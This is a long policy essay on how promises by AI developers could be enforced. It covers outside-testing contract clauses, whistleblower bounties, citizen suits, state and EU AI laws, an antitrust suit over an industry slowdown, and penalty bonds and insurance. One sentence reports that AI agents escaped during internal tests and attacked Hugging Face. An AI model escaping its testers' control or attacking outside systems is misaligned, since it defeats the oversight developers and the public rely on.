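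OpenAI may no longer intend to keep the promise. Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, writing only that OpenAI expected to work at times with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. He also reserved the right to change the principles. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. But the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) therefore rated OpenAI as complying with the duty to publish the Charter, and asked whether the company still stood by the promise and how it would carry it out.

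A narrower version might be enforceable. OpenAI could let an independent panel decide when another developer met the trigger, and promise to pause its largest training runs for six months after the panel's decision. An outsider could check that the panel had announced its decision and, with access to computing records, that OpenAI had paused. The promise would carry less antitrust risk because OpenAI would make it to a safety group rather than a competitor, though lawyers would still need to check it.

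### Calls for an independent enforcer

In June 2025, during the fight over OpenAI's restructuring, Dorff and Whitmer (2025), in *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose*, called for an enforcer "truly independent with the resources and incentives to protect the public interest". They suggested the attorneys general or a commission of AI experts. They also wanted the company's charter to explain in more detail what it means for AGI to be safe and to benefit everyone, which would have given an enforcer a firmer standard to apply.

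The EyesOnOpenAI coalition wanted a new nonprofit with authority to monitor OpenAI, Nonprofit Quarterly reported. OpenAI would transfer to it the charitable assets that OpenAI's business did not use, and the nonprofit would choose its board through a transparent process. The transfer would have paid for enforcement, so the nonprofit would not have had to ask OpenAI for money each year. The final agreements did not create this nonprofit.

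OpenAI has since signed contracts that give outsiders access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, says that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. Six people from Apollo will spend four months there. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to publicly explain the limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Transluce's agreement, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, lasts six weeks.

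These pilots make it easier to learn of a breach, but a group that hopes for another contract has a reason to soften its criticism. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security flaw, but if the delay lasts until after the model's release, an enforcer would be too late to stop the release. A stronger contract would have one group test the model and give a different group the right to go to arbitration.

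### A sample clause on outside testing

The following clause is a sketch of such a contract. A real one would need longer definitions.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Promise | The company will not release a covered model until an outside tester has had full access to the final version for 30 days and has sent a written report to the company and the enforcers. |
| Trigger | A model is covered if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or if it outscores all the company's released models on a published set of tests. Release means giving outsiders access to the model or connecting it to the internet. |
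| Notice | The company will tell the enforcers the release date and the tester's name 45 days ahead. It will choose the tester from a list that the enforcers keep. |
| Enforcers | A named university, consumer group and safety institute may each enforce this clause alone. They may not test the company's models or take any other money from it. |
| Funding | The company will put $60 million into an account that an independent trustee controls, and restore it to that level every year. The account pays the enforcers' costs whether they win or lose, unless the arbitrator finds a claim frivolous. |
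| Remedy | An arbitrator appointed in advance will rule within seven days. If testing is incomplete, the arbitrator will order the company to withhold or withdraw the model. A company that has already released it will also pay $10 million for an independent investigation of its effects. |
| Settlement | A settlement is valid only if the arbitrator approves and publishes it. |
| Amendment | The clause lasts 15 years and binds affiliates and any buyer of the business. Changes need the consent of all three enforcers and six months' public notice, and do not apply to a model whose release the company has already announced. |

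At $20 million a case, the account could pay for three cases a year. The enforcers get no reward for winning, but they also have no costs to recover, so any enforcer that cares about the outcome can afford to act. The narrow trigger and the exception for frivolous claims should discourage weak cases.

The order to withhold the model is the clause's most important remedy. An arbitrator can decide whether 30 days have passed and a report exists without ruling on whether the model is safe. The $10 million payment is more likely to survive the penalty rule than a huge fine, because it reflects the likely cost of an investigation. Appointing the arbitrator in advance avoids the delay that occurred in the Accord cases. Because the definition of release includes connecting the model to the internet, the clause would cover some of the dangers that arise while a company is still testing a model.

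The company could still evade it by training a model just below the computing threshold, giving the tester a poor working environment or describing a new model as an update. The enforcers would need the right to inspect training records, and someone would have to revise the threshold as methods improved. If the enforcers could revise it alone, they would gain a power over the company that its board might refuse to grant. If they needed the company's consent, the threshold could become useless within a few years.

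### What a clause cannot cover

The sample clause makes the company obtain a report, but does not make it follow the report's advice. A stricter contract could forbid release if a model gave usable instructions for making a listed pathogen in more than a set number of attempts. That works for dangers that people already know how to measure. Other parts of a mission are harder to turn into terms that an arbitrator could apply:

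| Aim | What a contract can require | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Release only safe models | Outside tests, limits on measured dangers | New dangers, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk |
| Share the benefits | A percentage of profits, free access for named groups | Who deserves help most |
| Avoid a reckless race | A pause when a panel announces a trigger | Which competitor deserves trust |
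| Choose leaders who care about the mission | Independence rules, term limits | Character, and when to dismiss a chief executive |
| Benefit all of humanity | A public report on agreed measures | How to weigh one group's gain against another's loss |

Tallarita's objection to contracts applies to the decisions in the right-hand column. A company could promise to let an outside panel make those decisions too, and an arbitrator could easily tell whether the company had obeyed the panel. But someone would then have to make sure the panel stayed faithful to the mission.

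## Bounties, shared penalties and citizen suits

Unlike a contract, a law can protect the public without the company's consent. A legislature can give outsiders a right to sue, pay them for winning and stop them from dropping a case in private. American lawmakers have recruited private enforcers against fraud, pollution, unpaid wages and price-fixing, on very different terms.

| Law | Who may act | What they can receive | Who controls the case | Who approves a settlement |
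|---|---|---|---|---|
| False Claims Act | Anyone who knows of a fraud on the federal government | 15–30% of the proceeds, plus legal costs | The government if it joins, otherwise the person who sued | The court and the US attorney general |
| Securities whistleblower programme | Anyone with original information | 10–30% of the sanctions collected | The regulator | The regulator, and a judge if the case is in court |
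| Clean Water Act | Anyone whom the pollution harms or may harm | Legal costs only | The person who sued | A judge, after the government has had 45 days to comment |
| California's Private Attorneys General Act | Employees who suffered a violation | 35% of the penalties, shared with affected colleagues, plus legal costs | The employee, unless the state takes the case | A judge |
| Federal antitrust law | Anyone injured in their business or property | Three times their loss, plus legal costs | The person who sued | A judge in a class action, otherwise nobody |

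### Suing on the government's behalf

Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers had cheated the Union army. The act allows qui tam suits, and a relator needs no permission to start one, unlike the relators who can help California police its charities. Under section 3730 of title 31 of the U.S. Code, the relator files the complaint in secret and gives the government nearly all her evidence. The government then has at least 60 days to investigate. She receives 15% to 25% of the proceeds if the government takes over the case, or 25% to 30% if it declines and she continues alone. A company that loses pays three times the government's loss, a penalty for each false claim and the relator's legal costs.

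Several rules address the problems that economists foresaw. A relator cannot drop the case unless the court and the US attorney general consent in writing, which makes it hard for the company to pay her to drop it. A judge can reduce the share of a relator who planned the fraud, and can order a relator who brings a frivolous case to pay the company's costs. But only one relator at a time can sue over the same facts, so if she handles the case badly, nobody except the government can step in.

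In the year to September 2025, settlements and judgments under the act exceeded $6.8 billion, a record, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion of that came from qui tam suits. Relators filed a record 1,297 new suits, and the government opened 401 investigations.

Relators received only about $330 million, or 6% of the qui tam total. *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025*, by the TAF Coalition, which campaigns for whistleblowers, attributes this to companies still appealing some of the largest judgments. The largest, about $1.6 billion, was against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson, in a case the government had declined to join. Miller Chevalier's *Janssen's Appeal of $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Verdict Raises Constitutional Questions* puts the tripled damages at $360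 million, which implies that the government lost $120 million. Penalties for individual claims made up the other $1.2 billion. A fixed penalty for each violation can therefore be a large threat even when the loss is small or hard to measure, as it would be if a company skipped a safety test.

The government can end a relator's suit over her objection. In September 2020 Brook Jackson joined Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial. After about two weeks, worried that the sites were breaking the trial's rules, she told the Food and Drug Administration, and Ventavia dismissed her the same day. She sued Ventavia, Pfizer and another contractor. The government first declined to join the case, then stepped in to end it, arguing that it had little merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies.

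A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal on 13 November 2026. Judge Willett (2026) wrote for the court that the claims "remain the Government's to control". This control lets the government end weak suits, but it could also protect an AI company that the administration favours or depends on.

Jackson's retaliation claim also failed. The act protects people who try to stop fraud on the government, and the trial court found that she had not alleged enough to show that she had tried to stop such fraud or that Ventavia knew she had. An engineer who warned her managers that a model was dangerous could be left unprotected for the same reason. A law meant to protect her would have to cover warnings about danger as well as fraud.

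Breaking a corporate mission does not usually defraud the government. But AI companies sell to federal agencies, and the Justice Department already uses the False Claims Act against contractors that knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements. If an agency's contract required outside safety tests and a company falsely certified that it had done them, an employee could sue. She would have to show that the tests mattered to the agency's decision to pay, a condition the Supreme Court emphasised in 2016. Agencies could therefore create a bounty for some safety breaches by changing the terms of their AI contracts.

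### Paying for tips

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, pays whistleblowers for information but does not let them run the case. Since 2010 it has had to pay an award when someone voluntarily provides original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The whistleblower does not have to risk $20 million on a lawsuit, but depends entirely on the SEC to act.

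The programme's payouts vary widely from year to year. WNN's *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* reports that awards fell from $600 million in fiscal year 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025. A single award of $279 million made up nearly half of the 2023 total. Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*, reports that awards recovered to more than $158 million in 2026, shared among 65 people, but she thinks the agency is still less generous than it was. Awards also depend on how much the SEC collects. The SEC (2026) reports obtaining orders for $1.095 billion in 2026, but one whistleblower whose help had saved its staff considerable time the year before received nothing because the agency had not collected any money.

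According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the agency pays more to whistleblowers who provide important information or help investigators, and it may pay more to those who first used their employer's internal reporting system. In fiscal year 2025 it reduced eight awards because the whistleblower had waited too long to report. These reductions discourage people from letting a wrong grow until it is worth more to report.

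When reporting is easy, agencies receive many useless tips. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in 2025, and two people sent roughly 12,000 of them. It denied awards to 275 people and barred five from its whistleblower programme for repeatedly filing frivolous claims.

An employee of an AI company could use the programme if the company had misled investors about safety. But if the company had described a dangerous model honestly, the employee would have no securities violation to report. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's confidentiality agreements, which they said discouraged staff from reporting to regulators.

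### Suits over pollution and wages

The Clean Water Act of 1972 lets people sue polluters but offers plaintiffs no bounty. The penalties go to the US Treasury, and a successful plaintiff recovers only legal costs. Environmental groups sue anyway because they care about the result. Factories must regularly report what they discharge, so a group can often prove its case from the polluter's own figures, an advantage that critics of AI companies lack.

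Plaintiffs must give the polluter and the government 60 days' notice, and cannot sue if the government is already prosecuting the case diligently. In 1992 the group Friends of the Earth gave notice to Laidlaw, which ran a waste incinerator in South Carolina and had repeatedly put too much mercury into a river. Laidlaw asked the state to sue it first. The company's lawyer drafted the state's complaint and paid the filing fee, and the state settled for $100,000 on the last day of the notice period. A federal judge ruled that the state had not prosecuted diligently, let the group's suit proceed and eventually imposed a penalty of $405,800. A law that gives officials priority over private enforcers needs a similar court check on whether the officials prosecuted diligently, or companies will choose the friendlier enforcer.

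The Supreme Court decided in 1987 that citizens cannot use the Clean Water Act to sue over violations that are entirely in the past. If an AI law had the same limit, a company could argue that skipping a test was a single past event. Lawmakers could prevent this by defining the violation as continuing for as long as the company offers the untested model.

California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2004 (PAGA) lets employees sue for penalties that the state could have collected for labour violations. An employee first notifies the state's labour agency, which can take the case itself. Until 2024, an employee who had suffered one violation could also sue over different violations that had affected only colleagues. That year the legislature limited such suits, raised the employees' share of penalties from 25% to 35%, and capped penalties for employers that had taken reasonable steps to comply.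 The cap gives companies a reason to improve their conduct before anyone sues.

PAGA also shows that a judge's approval can be a weak safeguard. In the two years to mid-2018, state officials reviewed 1,546 settlements and gave about three-quarters of them a failing or barely passing grade. They thought many of the lawyers had not properly protected the employees or the state. As with class actions, someone needs to be paid to argue against proposed settlements.

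### Do rewards bring out the truth?

The best-known evidence is *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, which traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them and the SEC 7%. In health care, where qui tam rewards are common because the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

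Employees had good reason to want compensation. Of those the researchers could identify by name, 82% said they had been dismissed, had resigned under pressure or had lost responsibilities. The researchers found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous suits. But health care differs from other industries in many ways besides its rewards, and the researchers could study only exposed frauds.

To test whether companies change their behaviour after a whistleblower wins, Jetson Leder-Luis, another economist, compared Medicare spending before and after several types of qui tam case. The cases recovered about $1.9 billion, and he estimated that they prevented nearly $19 billion of spending over the following five years. This is stronger evidence of deterrence, but Medicare's billing records make overcharging unusually easy to measure.

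Money may matter less to people who already feel a duty to report. In survey experiments, the law professors Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel found that rewards could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people considered the misconduct morally offensive. Many AI safety researchers might report a dangerous release without a reward if doing so would not ruin them, so protecting them could be a better use of money than a bounty.

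The worst abuses arise when suing is cheap and the defendant cannot afford to fight. In the early 2000s a California law firm, the Trevor Law Group, sued more than a thousand small businesses, many of them car repair shops, over minor violations and offered to settle for a few thousand dollars. At the time, the state's Unfair Competition Law let people sue without having lost anything. Voters ended that in 2004, so the nonprofits now suing five AI companies under the same law must show a loss. A large AI company can afford to defend itself, so nuisance suits are less likely to force it to settle, but an AI start-up would be in much the same position as the repair shops.

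AI may increase the number of suits in general. TAF Coalition reports that the Justice Department seems to attribute part of the growth in qui tam filings to "data miners", who use AI to search public records for signs of fraud. Data miners could help enforce a company's promises when breaches show up in public records, but they could not discover that a company had privately skipped a safety test.

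### Can someone sue without an injury?

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, so a plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury or face one. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not let everyone sue merely to make the government follow the law. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Court held that only the 1,853 whose reports the agency had sent to other businesses could recover damages, because the others, whose false records had stayed in its files, had not suffered a concrete harm.

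A person who objects to the release of an untested model is in a similar position until the model hurts someone. Friends of the Earth could sue Laidlaw because its members had stopped swimming and fishing in the river. A small increase in the risk of a catastrophe that threatens everybody equally causes no obvious equivalent injury. Offering a reward does not solve the problem, because the Supreme Court has also held that a plaintiff's interest in a bounty does not count as an injury.

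Qui tam suits avoid this obstacle. *Qui Tam* (Doyle, 2021) explains that relators "stand in the shoes of the United States", so the government's injury is enough. To use this method for AI safety, Congress would have to make the breach a violation against the United States, with a penalty owed to the government, and let private people collect it.

But that method faces a separate challenge under Article II, which gives executive power to the president. Defendants argue that a relator who sues for the United States exercises this power without answering to the president. In *Zafirov*, a case about alleged Medicare fraud, a Florida judge accepted part of the argument and held that a relator was an officer who had not been properly appointed. An appeals court reversed that decision on 1 September 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions*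 (2026) explains the court's reasoning that relators hold no continuing position because their role ends with the case.

The court sent two other constitutional arguments back to the Florida judge. Every federal appeals court that has ruled on qui tam suits has upheld them. But in 2023 Justice Clarence Thomas saw "substantial arguments" against them, and two other justices wanted the Supreme Court to consider the question in a suitable case. Janssen raised the same objections in its appeal, which went to mediation after a hearing in March 2026. A new federal bounty would probably face a challenge too.

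States have more freedom, because Article III does not bind their courts. Texas used that freedom in 2021 to let almost anyone sue a person who performed or assisted an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy, for at least $10,000. Abortions in the state fell by about half in the law's first month, although almost nobody had sued. The US Constitution still protected abortion at the time. A state bounty can therefore change conduct quickly, but it can also scare people out of exercising their rights. A Texas judge later dismissed one of the few suits because the plaintiff had suffered no injury, so a state's own constitution may impose a similar limit.

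### What AI laws offer now

Recent AI laws give enforcement to public officials, and none of those below pays a whistleblower.

| Law | Main enforcer | Largest penalty | Protection for employees who report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Safety staff can sue over retaliation |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | The state's general labour law |
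| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The EU's whistleblower directive |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. An employee responsible for assessing or managing serious risks may report a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If the company retaliates, she can sue and recover her lawyers' fees. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. SB 53's protection against retaliation does not cover most other employees, such as a salesperson who learns that the company hid a test result.

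The penalty is far too small to deter the early release in the earlier example, which earned the company an extra $500 million. The narrower framework that OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 also leaves a gap. Not For Private Gain points out that it largely covers models used outside the company. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, however, escaped during internal tests.

Only the attorney general can collect SB 53's penalties. Critics who claimed that OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex broke California's AI safety laws could complain to the state but could not seek a penalty themselves. A person who had lost money might be able to use the Unfair Competition Law to ask a court to stop a breach of SB 53. California courts sometimes let plaintiffs base such a claim on a statute that gives them no right to sue, but it is unclear whether they would do so for SB 53.

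**New York.** The RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties on large developers but creates no private right to sue over a breach. The state's general labour law protects current and former employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. This protection covers a wider range of staff than SB 53's special protection.

**European Union.** The Commission has the strongest penalty, a fine of up to 3% of annual turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. The EU's whistleblower directive prohibits retaliation and makes an employer that punishes a whistleblower prove it had another reason. People can send the Commission complaints and tips but cannot make it act on them. The closest thing to private enforcement is a separate EU law on collective actions, which lets approved consumer organisations seek court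 orders against breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers. These organisations receive no share of the Commission's fines.

US Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors from retaliation for reporting serious AI dangers or violations of federal law. They could complain to the Labor Department and, if it took too long, go to federal court for reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use contracts to make them give up these rights. The bill would not provide rewards for reporting or let anyone sue over the danger itself.

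### When customers sue against a slowdown

Private rights to sue can also work against safety. US antitrust law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain competition, and anyone who loses money because of one can recover three times the loss. Tripling makes up for the many agreements that nobody discovers or proves. A 2008 study by Robert Lande and Joshua Davis found that 40 successful private cases had recovered at least $18 billion. The plaintiffs' reward depends on how much competition the agreement prevented, even if the companies made it to protect the public.

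On 18 September 2026, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. Six days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together and strengthen its safety measures. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers argue that this was an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

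The plaintiffs will have to show the court evidence of an actual agreement, because four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything. The subscribers would also have to estimate how much better their chatbots would have been without the alleged slowdown.

But if the plaintiffs prove an agreement, its safety purpose may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, holding that competitors cannot defend an agreement under antitrust law by arguing that competition itself is harmful. If 30 million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, their combined loss would be $360 million, and the companies would owe triple that, or $1.08 billion. The plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one of the companies.

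The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also makes a safety argument. He told Huamani that AI could "spin out of human control" if companies controlled safety through "private self-serving agreements". Competitors could use safety as an excuse to save money or keep out new rivals. But a class action is a poor way to find out which slowdowns are justified, because the lawyers represent people who want better chatbots. A judge reviewing a settlement would ask whether it was fair to those subscribers. The settlement would also affect everyone else, but no one would represent them in the negotiations.

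A promise by one company carries much less antitrust risk. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) adds that they accept companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. A mission enforcer can therefore demand that a company keep its own safety promise, but would need the government's help to demand that it coordinate a pause with its rivals. Amodei had anticipated this problem in his essay and suggested that the government mediate talks between companies, or at least enable them.

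### Writing a bounty for broken missions

A legislature could build on SB 53, which already penalizes a company for breaking its own published safety rules. It would need to set minimum rules, so that companies could not avoid penalties by promising less. It could then let anyone with evidence of a breach file a secret complaint and give the attorney general 60 days to take over the case. Because a company can release a model much sooner than that, the person who filed should also be able to ask a judge for an immediate, temporary halt.

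The reward has to reflect what an insider risks. Consider an engineer who will lose $10 million in shares if the company dismisses her. If reporting a breach carries a 50% chance of dismissal, it costs her $5 million on average. If the report has a 40% chance of leading to a penalty, the reward must exceed $12.5 million for money alone to persuade her. A 30% share of the penalty would pay that much only if the penalty were above about $42 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so a 30% share would be at most $300,000.

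A much smaller reward would be enough if the law made the company restore her shares after a retaliatory dismissal and pay her while the case continued. The protection should also cover contractors and former employees, since they may know just as much and have less to lose.

A percentage also works badly when a report prevents harm, because there may be no money to share. The law could instead set a fixed reward, say $5 million, for evidence that stops an untested release, and a smaller one for evidence that arrives afterwards. Developers could pay in advance into a fund for these rewards. The fund should not pay anyone who caused a breach in order to report it. Evidence should be reviewed in secret if publishing it might help others misuse the model.

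A company could offer similar payments voluntarily, as many do for people who find security flaws. But a company that runs its own bounty can use it to buy silence. In 2016 hackers stole data about 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme and had them sign agreements to keep the theft secret. Its security chief was convicted in 2022 of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

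A credible bounty for reporting mission breaches would therefore need an independent body to hold the money and judge the claims. Its terms should release employees from confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting, and leave them free to go to regulators as well. The body should also report each verified breach to the attorney general, and to any group with a contractual right to sue, before paying the claimant, so that the company could not use the payment to keep the breach secret.

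## Bonds, insurance and investor claims that make a broken promise costly

An employee who claims a bounty has to accuse her own employer. Some financial contracts make misconduct costly without relying on her to report it. They pay out when a measurable event occurs, so the people with money at stake have a reason to watch for it. The table shows how money moves in five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What moves the money | Who pays | Who receives it |
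|---|---|---|---|
| Target-linked bond | The borrower misses a stated target | The borrower | Bondholders |
| Liability insurance | Someone wins a claim for harm | The insurer | The injured person |
| Catastrophe bond | A defined disaster happens | Investors in the bond | The insurer or company that the bond protects |
| Securities claim | The share price falls when a falsehood comes out | The company and its insurers | Investors who paid too much |
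| Short sale | The share price falls | Other investors in the shares | The short seller |

### Bonds with a penalty rate

A bond is a loan that investors can trade. With a sustainability-linked bond, the borrower can spend the money on anything but pays a higher interest rate if it misses a social or environmental target. The usual penalty is 0.25 percentage points (25 basis points) a year.

Research suggests that these bonds put little pressure on borrowers. *Pricing of Sustainability-Linked Bonds* (Feldhütter, Halskov and Krebbers, 2024) uses bond prices to estimate that borrowers' average chance of missing a target is between 14% and 39%, and concludes that companies choose easy targets. Investors accepted interest rates only one or two basis points lower in return for the label. An earlier study by Julian Kölbel and Adrien-Paul Lambillon put the average saving at about 29 basis points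 and found that for most of the bonds the saving exceeded the largest possible penalty. If they were right, many borrowers could miss their targets and still save money.

Enel, an Italian power company, is the largest corporate issuer of sustainability-linked bonds. It aimed to emit no more than 148 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2023, but emitted 160. The miss raised the interest rate on ten bonds, about a third of its sustainability-linked debt, according to IPE, a magazine for pension funds. The higher rate applied to about €10 billion of debt and cost roughly €25 million a year. IEEFA, an energy research institute, calculates that this was 1% of Enel's interest bill and 0.1% of its 2023 earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Over the bonds' full lives, the penalty could reach about €96 million, according to GlobalCapital's *After its step-up,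 Enel should issue an SLB*. Enel also had a €13.5 billion credit line tied to its targets, but BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that the penalty was only five basis points (0.05 percentage points).

Bloomberg's *Top Issuer in $250 Billion ESG Bond Market Risks Trigger Event* reported that the Anthropocene Fixed Income Institute, which studies bond markets, called Enel's target "highly unlikely" to be met about six months before Enel announced the higher rate. Investors acted on such forecasts. On the day of the announcement, one of the affected bonds outperformed a similar Enel bond without a target, according to Energy Connects' *Enel Forced to Raise Coupons on $11 Billion of ESG Bonds*. Enel paid without disputing the increase, so nobody had to sue.

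But Enel missed its target largely because Italy and Spain made power companies burn more coal after Russia invaded Ukraine. The bonds penalised Enel for something it only partly controlled, and GlobalCapital thought this lack of control spared Enel the embarrassment that might have hurt more than the financial penalty.

### The same bond for an AI company

Suppose an AI company borrows $10 billion and promises that outsiders will test every new model for 30 days before release. If it breaks the promise, its interest rate rises by 0.25 percentage points, which costs it $25 million a year. In the earlier example, releasing early brought in an extra $500 million, so the penalty would take 20 years to cancel the gain. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, which works out to $25 million in a little over three hours.

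On a $10 billion bond with five years left, a one-point rise in the interest rate would cost the company $500 million, ignoring discounting. If outsiders had only a 50% chance of detecting the breach, the penalty would have to be two points to keep the expected cost the same. A two-point penalty would not be absurd for a company that already borrows at high rates. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes that finance Anthropic's chip rental. A two-point rise on $42 billion would cost $840 million a year. Rijo also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of Anthropic's funding to revenue targets. Large financiers already attach conditions to an AI company's money, and could in principle attach safety conditions too.

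Bondholders would profit from the breach. A pension fund with $100 million of the bonds would receive an extra $250,000 a year, so it has a reason to report a skipped test. It would have a reason to prevent one only if the breach might bankrupt the company, since the fund could then lose the whole $100 million.

The borrower also has a say in who decides whether it missed the target. The rate on one later Enel bond rises only after an outside verifier publishes a report, according to terms published by FinancialReports. If an AI company chose and paid the verifier, it could pick a lenient one. Bondholders would want a strict one because they earn more interest if the company misses its target, so the contract could let them choose. It could also send most of the extra interest to independent safety research and leave bondholders just enough to make monitoring the company worthwhile.

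### Insurers as inspectors

A liability insurer loses money if its customer harms someone, so it has a reason to prevent the harm. It can inspect customers, charge careless ones more or refuse to sell them a policy. The Hartford Steam Boiler company has sent engineers to check its customers' boilers since the 1860s. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article published by the OECD, argues that insurers should do the same for AI by requiring adversarial tests, documentation and plans for handling incidents.

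In 2026 many insurers were refusing to cover AI. *Protecting Your Organization from AI Insurance Exclusions* (Jeziorski, 2026) describes insurers adding sweeping AI exclusions when businesses renewed their cyber, professional and general liability policies. In January, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for most US commercial insurers, published forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one exclusion for any claim "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". A policy with that clause would cover very little for a company that sells generative AI. Insurers are also separately narrowing directors' and employment policies, and Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'* warns that a company may find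 that no single policy covers its loss.

AI developers are especially hard to insure because thousands of businesses use the same few models. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a fault in a widely used model. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources put the figure much lower. By comparison, Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Anthropic warns in its share filing that losses from a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). An insurer that lacks the expertise to price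 a model's risks is also unlikely to inspect the model well.

Some start-ups are starting to fill the gap in insurance for AI risks. Testudo offers such cover, according to S&P Global. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies through Lloyd's of London in 2025. It assesses an AI system first, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than expected. This gives the insurer a reason to test the system, but a chatbot that makes more mistakes than before is a much smaller problem than one that helps someone build a weapon.

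The insurer with money at stake often cannot inspect the developer. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft cap their liability to business customers at 12 months of fees, according to the newsletter P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. If a hospital pays $1 million a year for a model and the model's mistake costs the hospital $50 million, most of the loss falls on the hospital and its insurer. That insurer has no contract with the developer, so it can only press the hospital to choose a safer supplier.

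Even a willing insurer could not deter the early release through its premiums. Suppose a $500 million policy has a 2% chance of paying out in full, so a fair premium is $10 million. If skipping safety tests raises that chance to 6%, the premium rises to $30 million. The company would still gain by releasing early, since it would pay $20 million more in premiums and earn $500 million. Insurance can also weaken deterrence, because the company no longer bears the first $500 million of the harm it causes.

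An insurer's refusal to cover an AI company would be a stronger threat if the law required insurance, as it does for nuclear power. Each US nuclear plant must carry $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors must contribute. The limit on their contributions is more than $150 million per reactor, which brings the total available to about $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a reason to care whether the others are safe. A similar pool would give AI companies a financial interest in stopping a competitor's reckless release, and they would understand the technology better than any insurer. But they might also use the pool's safety rules to keep out smaller rivals, so a regulator would have to approve the rules.

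### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond raises money for a disaster before it happens. Suppose investors put $1 billion into a protected account for three years and receive $60 million a year on top of ordinary interest. They get the $1 billion back unless a defined disaster occurs, in which case the account pays for the damage and they lose their money. Holders of a target-linked bond, by contrast, gain from a breach.

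Insurers have long used these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. In January 2023 the insurer Beazley sold a $45 million bond against large cyberattacks, and several bigger ones followed that year. A bond for AI could use a similar trigger, such as insured losses above $5 billion from a single model. If investors demanded $60 million a year to cover one developer and $120 million to cover another, the public could use those prices to roughly compare the two companies' risks. The prices would be informative because investors lose money when they misjudge the risk.

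However, investors can price hurricane bonds using more than a century of storm records, and nobody has comparable data on AI disasters. Investors also tend to spread their money over many bonds rather than inspect what each one covers, so an investor with $5 million in an AI bond would be unlikely to spend $1 million studying the developer's safety tests. The contract would have to pay for an inspector and let the inspector raise the developer's price when the developer became careless. Paying the developer after a disaster would reduce its losses, so the money should go to the victims.

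### Suits by misled investors

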